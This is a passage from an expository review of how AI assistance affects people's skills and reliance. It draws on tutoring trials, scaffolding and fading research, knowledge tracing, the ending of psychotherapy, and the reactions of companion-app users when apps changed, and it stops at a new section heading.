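In other randomised trials, AI help improved what people could do without it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged university teachers to build AI tools for their own courses. The tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams across 7,200 students and three semesters. This is the strongest evidence that an assistant can improve people's own abilities, because it comes from real courses over a long period. The teachers built many different tools, so it is harder to say which features helped.

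*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares an AI tutor called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, which English pupils usually take at sixteen. Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on a later test, compared with 11.39 for the others, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. But 31% of the pupils missed that test, and more of them came from the ordinary revision group. If the pupils missing from that group were its stronger ones, the true gap is smaller.

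In an earlier study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, against less than 2% for those with no help. The help included worked solutions, so seeing a solution doesn't necessarily harm learning. The effect may depend on whether the learner follows the steps or just copies the final answer.

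Several trials compared AI with human teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. Pupils supported by a Google model trained for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. This comparison does not show how pupils would have done with no tutor. In *StudentBench* (2026), an hour with an AI tutor and an hour with a human tutor produced equivalent gains on new questions from the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a physics trial in which undergraduates learned more, at least in the short term, from a purpose-built AI tutor than from interactive classes.

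These results are compatible with the harmful ones. Liu's and Bastani's comparison groups were practising the same problems themselves, which is a good way to learn, so an assistant that replaced the practice had to teach a lot just to match it. Most of the successful trials also used help designed to teach. That design doesn't guarantee a gain, since GPT Tutor had it too and produced none, but a general-purpose assistant that answers whatever people ask is less likely to produce one.

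### How two similar people can end far apart

Outside experiments, people choose how much help to get with each task, based partly on how earlier tasks turned out. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model mathematically where this could lead. In their model, practice builds skill, delegation lets it decay, and good results from the assistant lead people to delegate more.

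Let s be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, d the share of tasks they delegate, and a the assistant's skill. With Huang and Vishnoi's default settings for how fast skills fade and habits change, the two equations are:

change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − 2ds]

change in d = 3d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first bracket, (1 − d)(1 − s) is the gain from practice, which is large when people do most tasks themselves and still have much to learn. The loss from disuse, 2ds, is large when they delegate a lot and have a lot to forget. The second bracket compares how badly the person does alone, (1 − s)², with how badly the assistant does, (1 − a)². Delegation rises if the assistant does better and falls if the person does better. The factors outside the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

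Suppose Mira and her colleague Jonas each hand 30% of their spreadsheet work to an assistant with a skill of 0.5. Mira's skill is 0.45 and Jonas's is 0.55.

Mira's gain from practice is 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 and her loss from disuse is 2 × 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.27, so at first she improves. But the assistant is slightly better than she is, so she gives it more of the work, practices less, and loses more skill from disuse. Her skill peaks at about 0.48, just short of the assistant's, and then falls until she is delegating everything.

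Jonas's gain from practice is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 and his loss is 2 × 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.33, so his skill falls slightly at first. But he does better than the assistant, so he delegates less to it. Soon he practises enough to improve again, and he ends up fully skilled and delegating nothing. A manager who tracked both people's early progress would have worried about Jonas, even though the other person was the one at risk.

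They end up differently only because each changes how much they delegate in response to results. If both had kept delegating 30%, both would have settled at a skill of 0.54. A better assistant leads more people to delegate everything. If its skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, Jonas ends up doing so too, because it now outperforms him from the start.

Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to data about people, and it leaves out defences that real users have. Mira might notice that she was forgetting things, or want to learn for its own sake. She might also learn by reading the assistant's formulas. When Huang and Vishnoi added that kind of learning to the model, the bad outcome remained, though skill in it settled above zero.

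The experiments give good reason to think that one part of the model is right, that people learn less when an assistant replaces their practice. There are also signs that people delegate more as they work. Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment began by asking a question or two and ended by having the assistant write all of the code. It is harder to detect whether people lose skills they already have, because the experiments are so short.

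### Effects over months

Some evidence of decay comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of several centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. These doctors already had the skill, so the drop is more worrying than a poor quiz score on a new library. But nobody randomised the introduction of AI, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. The same paper describes a study over several weeks in which AI help immediately raised people's accuracy, but their accuracy before they received help in each session did not detectably improve.

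*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of students' answers on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The researchers compared problems that were easier to hand to AI with ones that were harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work, but they did not run a randomised experiment. The comparisons rule out some other explanations, though another change that affected the same problems at the same time could still be responsible.

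*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that trials can measure learning but seldom on a large scale, while companies' usage records cover many people but don't test what they can do alone. The three-semester university trial avoided this problem because students sit exams anyway, but most workplaces have nothing similar. It is still unknown whether a programmer who uses an assistant every day for a year becomes worse at the job without it, or how quickly a few weeks of practice would bring the skill back.

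## How do teachers withdraw help as a learner improves?

Teachers had to deal with help that replaces learning long before chatbots existed. Their usual answer is scaffolding, giving support and reducing it as the learner improves. The term comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which studied a single tutor teaching young children to build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The paper described scaffolding as help that let a child finish something "beyond his unassisted efforts".

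Wood and colleagues listed six jobs for the tutor: getting the child interested, simplifying the task, keeping the child working on it, pointing out the features that mattered, managing frustration and demonstrating. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the education writer Hendrick notes that half of these concern motivation, which later accounts often neglect.

In a study from the year before, recounted by VanLehn et al. (2007), Wood and a colleague watched people teach children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly put the whole puzzle together and then asked the child to do the same, which the researchers called "disastrous". Nobody had assigned the tutors to these styles, so the children they taught may have differed too.

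Later writers connected scaffolding with the zone of proximal development, an older idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the distance between what a learner can solve alone and what they can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. It closely resembles need, since both compare how people do with and without help, but the zone only includes what the learner can do when guided. If an assistant solves a differential equation for a six-year-old, the child's results with and without the assistant will differ greatly, but the equation is still outside the child's zone.

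*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, identifies three features of scaffolding:

- contingency, or fitting the help to what the learner currently understands
- fading, or reducing the help over time
- transfer of responsibility, or handing the task over to the learner

Suppose a colleague is teaching Mira the formula that matches invoices to payments. The colleague finds out whether she knows how to look up a value in another sheet, explains less each time, and eventually leaves her to choose the columns and check the result. That last step can fail even if Mira no longer needs the explanations. She might type every formula herself and still wait for her colleague to tell her whether it is right.

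Fading refers only to what the helper does. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a study of AI coaching for people writing in a second language, distinguishes fading from maintenance, which is what learners can keep doing once the support is unavailable. A withdrawal test measures maintenance.

According to *Teacher Scaffolding in Small-Group Work*, by van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, ordinary teachers rarely scaffold. The researchers' training programme had teachers diagnose what a student understood, check that diagnosis, give help that fitted it, and check what the student had learned. An AI assistant that answers straight away skips the first two steps.

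### A famous rule that didn't replicate

In 1978 Wood and two colleagues tested the rule that a tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success. They taught a construction task to four groups of eight children. In one group, the tutor followed the rule. In the other three, the tutor either demonstrated, only talked, or switched between the two. The children taught by the rule did far better afterwards. Hendrick gives the effect sizes as 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. Even at the lower figure, a child taught by the rule would do better than a child taught another way about 99 times in 100, which is hard to believe of any teaching method.

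Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and registered their plans in advance. The children taught by the rule did no better alone than the others. The tutors followed their instructions about as closely as in 1978 (69% of the time, compared with 70%), so carelessness doesn't explain the different result. Hendrick reports that three of the four groups performed much as they had in the original. The group taught by the rule differed because its eight children in 1978 had attempted the task far more often. Those children may have been unusually keen.

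The replication removes most of the support for the rule, but it doesn't show that withdrawing help is pointless. The experiment compared ways of teaching, and all four groups received help and then worked alone, so there was no group whose help continued. The children were also very young. Smit told Hendrick that many lost attention, and she suspects they couldn't yet stay focused on a task together with an adult. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she says the study doesn't conclude that scaffolding never works.

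The tutor also has to decide what counts as a failure, which is harder when a child is shy and slow to start, as some in the replication were. Wood wrote, 25 years after the experiment, that he no longer thought it straightforward to know when to step in. Software could follow the rule more strictly than any human tutor, but somebody would still have to decide how long a learner should be silent before the program offers a hint.

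### Worked examples with missing steps

Researchers who build tutoring software call the problem of deciding how much help to give the "assistance dilemma". Learners who get too much help copy without thinking, while those who get too little flounder and may give up or practise mistakes. The best balance depends on the learner and the task, and nobody has found a general formula for it.

The best-studied compromise uses worked examples, which are problems presented with every step of the solution. According to Renkl and Atkinson, in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, beginners learn more from studying examples than from solving problems, but the reverse is true later on. They attribute this to limited attention. A beginner solving a problem has to keep in mind what is given and what is wanted while searching for a way to get from one to the other. That search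 can take up so much attention that little is left for understanding the method. As the method becomes familiar, the search gets easier, and solving problems becomes better practice than reading solutions.

Fading turns this into a sequence. Take two loudspeakers, with resistances of 16 and 8 ohms, wired in parallel to a 6-volt battery. A student who wants the total resistance goes through three steps:

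1. Divide the voltage by each resistance to get the two currents, 0.375 and 0.75 amps.
2. Add the currents, which gives 1.125 amps.
3. Divide the voltage by that total, which gives about 5.3 ohms.

In a sequence of three-step problems, the first problem shows every step. The next leaves the third step blank, another leaves the second and third blank, and eventually the student does all three. Removing the last step first generally works better than starting with the first step.

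*Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* compares fading with alternating full examples and full problems. Fading reliably helped students with problems similar to the practice ones, but didn't reliably help with problems that differed more. The researchers therefore added prompts that asked students to identify the principle behind each worked step. The prompts were meant to make it harder for students to fill in a blank by imitating the previous example.

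### When a fixed schedule fails

Most early studies of fading removed steps at a set pace, whether or not the student was keeping up. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared that approach with fading that responded to each student. They randomly assigned 65 American high school students who had not studied circuits to one of two versions of a computer lesson on parallel circuits. In the fixed version, the number of blank steps rose by one after every two problems. In the adaptive version, it rose only when the student had filled in the current blanks correctly. A student who got a step wrong saw that step worked out in the next problem.

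On later problems similar to the practice ones, the adaptive group averaged 94.9 and the fixed group 86.8. The whole difference came from students with lower school grades, who averaged 94.6 with adaptive fading and 77.1 with the fixed schedule. Students with higher grades did equally well either way, but they scored so close to the top of the scale that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. The adaptive group also spent slightly less time practising.

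Part of the gain may have come from starting practice earlier rather than from adapting, because the adaptive version asked students to fill in a step in the second problem and the fixed version didn't until the third. The test came straight after the lesson, so it is weak evidence of what the students remembered a month later. On problems with a different structure, the adaptive group averaged only 20 and the fixed group 7, so neither had learned much that it could apply to an unfamiliar circuit.

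A fixed schedule can also be too slow. Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein (2007), in *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning*, tested what 235 engineering students already knew, then assigned them to one of three paces. One group went straight from an introduction to solving whole problems, another had one fewer worked step in each new problem, and the slowest had one fewer every two problems. Every group had twelve steps to solve themselves, so the slower groups got extra examples without getting less practice. Students who knew little did best at the slow pace on problems like those they had practised, but students who knew a lot did worse at that pace than at either of the others.

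Guidance that helps novices can hinder people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that experienced learners have to reconcile the guidance with a method they already have, which takes attention and teaches them nothing new. An assistant that explains every formula at length could therefore help Mira but hinder the accountant who already knows what she is doing.

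A fixed schedule thus fails when it moves on after mistakes the student hasn't understood, or when it makes a student sit through steps they already know. It can work for a class whose members start at about the same level, and the 2007 experiment suggests first using a test to sort students into groups. In *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) studied a program that coaches students through problems, first in a laboratory and then in a classroom. Adding examples that faded on a fixed schedule improved learning, and fading them according to each student's understanding improved it further.

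### Evidence that fading may not matter much

Reviews of a much larger set of studies are less encouraging. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) pooled 35 studies of software that supports students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Support that changed with students' performance had larger effects than support that faded on a fixed schedule, which agrees with the circuit experiments. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* then found that studies with no fading had larger effects than those with fixed fading.

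The finished analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), covers 144 experimental studies and doesn't confirm either difference. Scaffolding had an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations, which means a typical student who had it did better than about two thirds of those who didn't. The effect did not vary with whether the support changed over time, or with the rule used to decide when to change it. Anyone who claims that scaffolding works because it is gradually withdrawn needs to explain this result.

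Fading may still matter in some settings. The analysis compares studies that differed in subject, age group and much else, whereas the circuit experiments randomly assigned similar students to different kinds of fading. The analysis also covers open-ended problems, such as projects in which students must work out what to investigate, and it is much less clear which piece of help to remove next in these than in a three-step calculation. Some designers may have faded support at bad moments, and their results would cancel out the gains from others who did it well.

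Adaptive fading probably beats a fixed schedule for problems with clear steps, but its value elsewhere is unproven. Students in many of these studies evidently learned from support that never faded, which suggests that what the support makes a student do matters at least as much as when it goes away. Even if a prompt to plan an investigation stays on the screen all term, the student still has to do the planning, whereas a finished answer leaves the student nothing to do.

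In one experiment, reported in *From Dissimilar to Similar*, students learned most when their help increased over time. They solved problems with worked examples beside them, a setup in which many students simply copy. One group started with examples very similar to their problems and got less similar ones over time, as in ordinary fading. A second group started with dissimilar examples and got more similar ones, so their help increased. A third had very similar examples throughout. The group whose help increased also spent more time looking at the problem solution, which the researchers take as a sign that they were thinking harder.

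This resembles a teaching method that the learning scientist Manu Kapur calls productive failure. Students first attempt a problem they haven't been taught to solve, and usually fail. The teacher then explains the standard solution and compares it with what they tried. The failed attempt is meant to show students what the solution has to achieve, so that they understand the explanation better. The method works only if students know enough to make a sensible attempt and receive the explanation afterwards.

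Whether beginners should start with complete examples or try the problem first, as in productive failure, depends largely on what they would do with the examples. A beginner who studies each line gets the benefit that Renkl and Atkinson describe, but one who copies the last line gets hardly any and would probably learn more by trying first. Chatbot users often ask just for the answer, as most of those with GPT-5 did in Liu's fraction experiment, so an assistant that began with full solutions and planned to fade them later might never produce the learning that plan depends on.

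### Why success with help says little about skill

To fade help according to performance, a teacher needs to know how good the learner is, and performance during practice can be misleading. For example, people practising a throw or a timed arm movement tend to do better while someone tells them their error after every attempt. But in several experiments, they did worse in a later test without feedback than people who had received it only some of the time. They had probably come to rely on being told and hadn't learned to feel their own errors. For some complex movements, however, frequent feedback seems to help.

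Many tutoring programs estimate skill with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats a skill as something a learner either has or hasn't mastered and keeps a running probability of mastery, p. Two other numbers allow for misleading answers. The slip rate, s, is the chance that someone who has mastered the skill gets a question wrong anyway. The guess rate, g, is the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it gets the question right. After a correct answer, the new estimate is:

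new p = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

The top line is the chance that the learner has mastered the skill and answers correctly. The bottom line is the total chance that the learner answers correctly, whether or not they have mastered the skill.

Suppose a program estimates a 0.4 chance that Mira has mastered lookup formulas, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. She then writes one correctly on her own. The chance that she has mastered them and doesn't slip is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that she hasn't mastered them but guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the total chance of a correct answer is 0.48. The new estimate of mastery is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, nearly double the old one.

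Now suppose Mira had an assistant open, and its help made a correct formula 90% likely even for someone who hasn't mastered the skill. The guess rate becomes 0.9, and the denominator becomes 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90. The estimate stays at 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4, because a correct formula is now equally likely whether or not she has mastered the skill.

A correct answer after partial help is still some evidence of skill. If a hint gives someone without the skill an even chance of success, a correct answer raises the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.55. A program that ignores the help can overestimate the learner's skill. If it kept the guess rate at 0.2 while Mira pasted in three correct formulas from the assistant, its estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.75, 0.93 and then 0.98, and it would withdraw its support too early. It would probably have made the same mistake with the Turkish students whose practice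 grades improved with GPT Tutor but whose exam results did not.

The full method also adds a small amount after each question, because people learn from practice. If t is the chance that someone who hasn't mastered the skill masters it during one question, the estimate rises by (1 − p)t. With t at 0.1, Mira's estimate of 0.4 from the assisted formula would rise to 0.46. But that increase comes entirely from the developer's assumption about how much people learn from assisted practice, which is what is in doubt.

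A developer can deal with this by counting any step on which the learner asked for a hint as unsolved, which is cautious but underrates people who ask for hints they don't need. Occasional questions without help provide better evidence. Each blank step in a faded example is a short test as well as practice, and the adaptive lesson on circuits used the results to decide what to show next.

All of this depends on answers that someone can mark. It suits circuits and spreadsheet formulas, but nobody could set a slip rate or a guess rate for Mira's career decision. The basic version also doesn't allow for forgetting, so its estimates go out of date if a learner stops practising.

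## How do therapists prepare clients to manage without them?

Teachers can gradually withdraw their help because they can test what a learner does alone. Therapists have less evidence, since they can't test how a client copes with a bad evening, but they also expect most clients to leave. They call the planned ending of psychotherapy "termination" and treat it as a stage of the work in which the client prepares to manage without them.

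### Eight tasks for the last sessions

In 2017 Norcross, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 65 expert therapists about how they end a successful treatment. The experts belonged to six schools, including psychoanalysis and cognitive behavioural therapy, which disagree about much else. They largely agreed on eight tasks, which three of the researchers describe in an article for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. The tasks serve four purposes:

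| Purpose | What the therapist does |
|---|---|
| Face the ending | Reminds the client when therapy will stop and discusses what that will be like; talks about feelings on both sides, including loss |
| Review the gains | Goes over what has improved and helps the client understand why |
| Credit the client | Puts the gains down to the client's effort and expresses pride in them |
| Rehearse setbacks | Discusses relapse and how to cope with it; plans how the client will practise new skills in daily life; presents future problems as normal; explains that the gains are likely to spread to other areas |

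Suppose Mira had seen a therapist about her loneliness and had since joined a choir. Near the end of therapy, the therapist would ask what had changed and point out that Mira herself had rung the choir and turned up. If she credited the therapist with the change, she would have good reason to fear losing the therapist. They would then discuss what she might do when the choir stops for the summer. The therapist would also tell her that she could return to therapy.

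The experts also suggested scheduling breaks before the final session, so that clients can test how they manage without therapy while the therapist is still available to help with any problems. The survey collected the opinions of experienced therapists, but didn't test whether clients do better when their therapists carry out the eight tasks.

In cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, therapists bring up the ending at the start. *Termination of psychotherapy* (Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran, 2025) describes how the client sets goals in the first sessions and estimates how long they will take to reach. The therapist then mentions the ending regularly and warns that progress will be uneven. The aim is for clients to become their own therapists. Towards the end, sessions go from every two weeks to monthly, quarterly and finally twice a year.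 This is a form of fading in which the therapist reduces how often help is available, rather than how much help the client gets with each problem.

### Who ends therapy, and why

Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of how individual therapy with adults ends. In several of them, clients initiated 59% to 67% of endings. But in one survey, therapists reported that 66% of endings were mutual and only 7% were the client's decision. Both findings could be roughly right, because clients often hint that they want to stop, which makes it hard to say who raised it.

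Clients and therapists disagree more clearly about why therapy ended. Between 40% and 53% of clients said they had stopped because they had reached their goals, but therapists gave that reason for only 11.5% to 27% of endings. (The review's own summary says therapists cited achieved goals more often, which doesn't fit these figures.) Clients also mentioned dissatisfaction, which therapists seldom did. In one study, 34% of clients said therapy was going nowhere. In another, 56% of therapists opposed the ending when a client proposed it. They may have foreseen a relapse or been reluctant to lose the client. Even a trained, well-meaning helper's opinion that someone still needs help is not neutral evidence.

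Clients whose therapy ended by agreement tended to be more satisfied and to have better outcomes, but the agreed ending may not be the cause. Improvement could easily lead to agreement, because clients who are improving have a reason to agree that they're finished, while those who are getting nowhere just stop coming. A good working relationship could also produce both the improvement and the agreement.

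These explanations are hard to separate. In *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post-traumatic stress disorder*, a 2026 survey in the Scottish health service, 47 clinicians reported on 139 patients. They said 86% of those who completed therapy had improved, compared with 62% of those whose therapy stopped before it was complete and 20% of those who dropped out. But only ten people dropped out, and the same clinicians judged both whether the therapy was complete and whether the patient had improved. A clinician is likely to call a therapy complete partly because the patient improved. To find out what the ending itself contributes, researchers would have to assign some clients to a planned ending and others to an ordinary last session.

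### Feeling lost afterwards

Most clients in the studies that Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed expressed more positive feelings about finishing therapy, such as pride and relief, than negative ones. But many also felt a loss, including people who had spent years in psychoanalysis and missed a relationship unlike any other they had. Clients felt worse when the therapist or outside circumstances had forced the ending, and some regretted it and thought they still needed treatment. When therapists stopped replying, clients were anxious and resentful, and often wondered what they had done wrong.

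These reactions may be more common than the main evidence on therapy suggests. *Patient experiences of psychological therapy for depression* (McPherson, Wicks and Tercelli, 2020), which combined 37 interview studies, points out that trials often collect too little information on harm, partly because people assume that talking can't do much.

Therapists can give clients the option of returning after treatment ends, and in one study 78% did so. In another, two thirds of clients contacted their therapist again within three years, mainly about issues related to the ending. Clients can usually resume treatment, but not keep texting their therapist. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *Time to Say Goodbye* (2025) advises therapists to explain before treatment ends that they won't be available for calls and messages afterward.

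### How much therapy is enough?

If therapists knew how many sessions people need, they could set the last one in advance. The dose-effect model, from 1986, treats sessions like doses of medicine, where each one helps, but by less than the one before. The original analysis estimated that about half of patients had measurably improved by session 8 and about three quarters by session 26.

The good-enough-level model, proposed ten years later, explains the same curve differently. People improve at different speeds and leave when they feel well enough. Suppose two clients both start with a distress score of 20 and stop at 10. Ana improves by 5 points a session and leaves after two sessions, while Ben improves by 1 point a session and leaves after ten. Among the clients still attending, the average gain is 3 points in each of the first two sessions and 1 point after that. The curve flattens because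 Ana left, even though neither client's progress slowed.

If sessions work like doses, people who have more of them should end up better. If people instead leave once they are well enough, as the good-enough-level model assumes, those who stay longer should do no better, and perhaps worse, because they respond more slowly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) tested this across 15 studies and 114,123 people and found no overall association between length of treatment and outcome. People who had longer treatment tended to start with worse symptoms and improve more slowly, as the good-enough-level model predicts.

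However, the estimate behind the first result is very imprecise. The correlation was −0.24, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.70 to 0.36. Bone and colleagues also found that most people improved within the range of sessions that dose-effect research had suggested, so they recommend flexible treatment lengths within limits. Callahan, Dziurzynski and Swift (2020) compared the models in 399 clients and defended the older dose-effect model in *The dose-effect model is good enough*.

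Even if the newer model is right, Ben might not have done as well with two sessions. Only an experiment that assigns people to different lengths of therapy can show what extra sessions do. Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders*, found 19 such trials, all at high risk of bias, with 3,447 participants in total. One compared 20 weeks of psychodynamic therapy with three years and found no evidence of a difference in symptoms or functioning. Another found that people did better when an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy included booster sessions. That gives some support to staying in touch after the main treatment, but Juul and colleagues conclude that the evidence on length is unclear.

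### Limits on time and money

A fixed limit on sessions may change how people use them. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* (De Geest and Meganck, 2019) describes a trial in which people with depression received either 8 or 16 sessions. By session 8, the 8-session group had improved more than the 16-session group. Clients and therapists may have worked harder because they knew time was short. Knowing that therapy was about to end may also have led clients to report less distress on the questionnaire, since people tend to report more when they are asking for help than when they are finishing treatment.

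A Dutch trial of the same two lengths also found that depression lifted sooner with the shorter course. By session 8, equal shares of both groups had improved in their relationships with other people, but by the end of treatment the share was 40% in the 16-session group and 18% in the 8-session group. This is only one trial, but it suggests that a helper who watches only symptoms could stop before a client's relationships have had time to change.

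In a large meta-analysis, 29% of clients dropped out of open-ended therapy, compared with 17.8% in time-limited therapy. The time limit itself may not explain the difference, because time-limited therapy is most common in controlled trials, which often exclude the clients most likely to drop out.

Many session limits exist to save money. In American managed care, the insurer decides how many sessions it will pay for, and four out of five psychologists in independent practice said that such caps interfered with treatment. Therapists told interviewers that under these limits they treated problems more superficially and directed clients more. Therapists have a financial interest in longer treatment, but that can't be the whole explanation for their objections, because in the Dutch trial about 43% of patients thought they had had too few sessions, while three quarters of the therapists thought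 the number was sufficient. Payment arrangements clearly can shorten therapy, but there is much less evidence on whether therapists who are paid by the session prolong it.

### Dependence on a therapist

Therapists have worried about dependent clients since Freud, but researchers have rarely measured dependency. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire for it in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care* and gave it to 742 outpatients. Its three parts measure submissiveness, need for contact, and the belief that there is no alternative. The items include whether clients present all their decisions to the therapist and whether they dread the end of the contact. A client could rely heavily on the therapist's judgement but have little need for the connection, or the reverse.

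*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, a study of an intensive day programme for depression, found that more dependent patients had more severe symptoms, with hints that they also had more symptoms when treatment ended. Dependence may slow recovery, but it is just as plausible that people who feel worse rely more on whoever is helping them. Relying on a therapist for a while may help some of them get through their depression.

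The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client "no longer needs the service", is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it. They should normally prepare the client first and suggest other sources of help.

Some clients never plan to stop, because they regard therapy as part of staying well. The American Board of Professional Psychology considers it ethical to go on seeing them if both sides think they benefit, but wants therapists to review periodically whether to continue. Therapists should consider whether the client has achieved what they can reasonably expect to, whether stopping would put those gains at risk, and whether the therapist is exploiting the client, financially or otherwise. The Board adds that long-term clients are often easy and enjoyable to work with, so therapists should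 ask who is benefiting more.

### What an assistant lacks

Mira's evening conversations have almost none of this structure. She began talking without telling the assistant that she wanted friends in her new city, and without an agreed goal, neither of them can tell when the conversations have helped enough. They also have no planned last conversation to prepare for. No supervisor asks why the conversations are continuing after six months, and no professional body could discipline the assistant.

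The assistant is also always available. A client who sees a therapist for an hour a week has to manage without one for the other 167 hours, and uses that time to try out what they have learned. If Mira can open the app whenever she feels lonely, she may never find out whether she could have coped or whether a neighbour would have been glad to talk.

Constant availability also weakens the mechanism in the good-enough-level model. People stop therapy at a good-enough point partly because another session requires money, time and travel. On a flat subscription, another chat costs Mira nothing extra, so she has no particular reason to ask whether she still needs it. We therefore shouldn't assume that users will stop using an assistant once they are well enough, as many clients seem to stop therapy.

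An assistant could easily copy some of what therapists do. It could ask Mira in the first week what she hoped would be different by the summer, credit her when she rang someone, and suggest a few evenings off. It could run through all eight tasks in a couple of minutes. But the tasks are meant for a relationship that both people expect to end, and Mira may want company, as from a friend, rather than treatment. For someone like her, the periodic review that therapists should give their long-term clients may be a better model than termination, since the therapist and client check whether the arrangement still does the client good without assuming that it has to stop. For the spreadsheet formulas, fading the assistant's help is enough, without a review or a formal ending.

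### When a company ends the relationship

Most endings that users of companion apps have experienced are nothing like termination in therapy. Apart from the apps' attempts to prolong a goodbye, the best-documented cases are sudden changes by the company. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play for users around the world. Companions that had acted as lovers the day before now answered "let's change the subject". According to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, users didn't know why the app had changed or how long the change would last, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, the company let existing users go back to the old version.

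The same researchers surveyed 101 Replika users who volunteered through fan forums on Reddit. On average, they felt closer to their companion than to their closest human friend. Such a sample is weak evidence about typical users, but the finding helps to explain the reaction.

The group later compared the Replika update with the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), in the Harvard Gazette, summarises the results. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the thirty days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

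OpenAI had announced its change in advance and Replika had not, but the apps differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from the smaller rise for ChatGPT whether a warning helps. The researchers counted words and did not examine anyone, and people who post on these forums are probably heavier users than most. Still, the results give developers reason to be careful about making an assistant colder to reduce emotional reliance. GPT-5 may have been less flattering, which would be good for many users, but some people experienced the change as losing someone.

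### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, asked why some people get over losing a chatbot companion and others don't. They used a language model to search more than 300,000 Reddit posts for accounts of such losses, then read roughly 800 themselves. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. They moved old chats to other services and looked for ways around new restrictions, and one described an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who believed the companion was gone for good were more likely to reflect on the loss and move on.

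Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily. One user made strict rules against sending one last message or looking for a replacement, and stressed that it was important not to face the problem alone.

But this comparison has the same weakness as the one between agreed and unagreed endings in therapy, because people who choose to leave may already be better prepared to manage alone.

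From these accounts and from research on grief, Poonsiriwong and colleagues derive four design principles:

- Closure: the ending should be clear, and users should be able to start it themselves.
- Restoration: the app should make room for mourning but also direct attention to what comes next.
- Practice: role-play should be a clearly labelled rehearsal for dealing with people, not a substitute for intimacy.
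- Relatedness: the app should encourage users to contact people they know.

Their mock-ups show a cloud-shaped companion, which users would expect to disappear eventually. When a user has managed to reach out to a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests it may be time to finish. The cloud tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". Another screen lets the user write to a real friend on the spot.

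Much of this resembles the eight tasks, particularly reviewing gains and crediting the user. But the principle of closure seems to conflict with the therapist's willingness to see clients again. The difference may be that a former client knows treatment is over and that the same therapist would be there if they went back, while Replika's users didn't know whether the companion they remembered still existed. An app could perhaps offer both a definite ending and a way back, if it was honest about what the user would find on returning.

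Nobody has yet tested these designs with users, and the designs assume that users have other support. Some people in the study had turned to an AI companion because it was the only place where they felt safe talking about their gender, sexuality or mental health. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge this and don't want to take away anyone's only support. A well-designed goodbye would be of little use to those users until they had other people to turn to. Whether training can make an assistant better at helping them find those people is a separate question.

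## How can a person's later performance alone become the reward?

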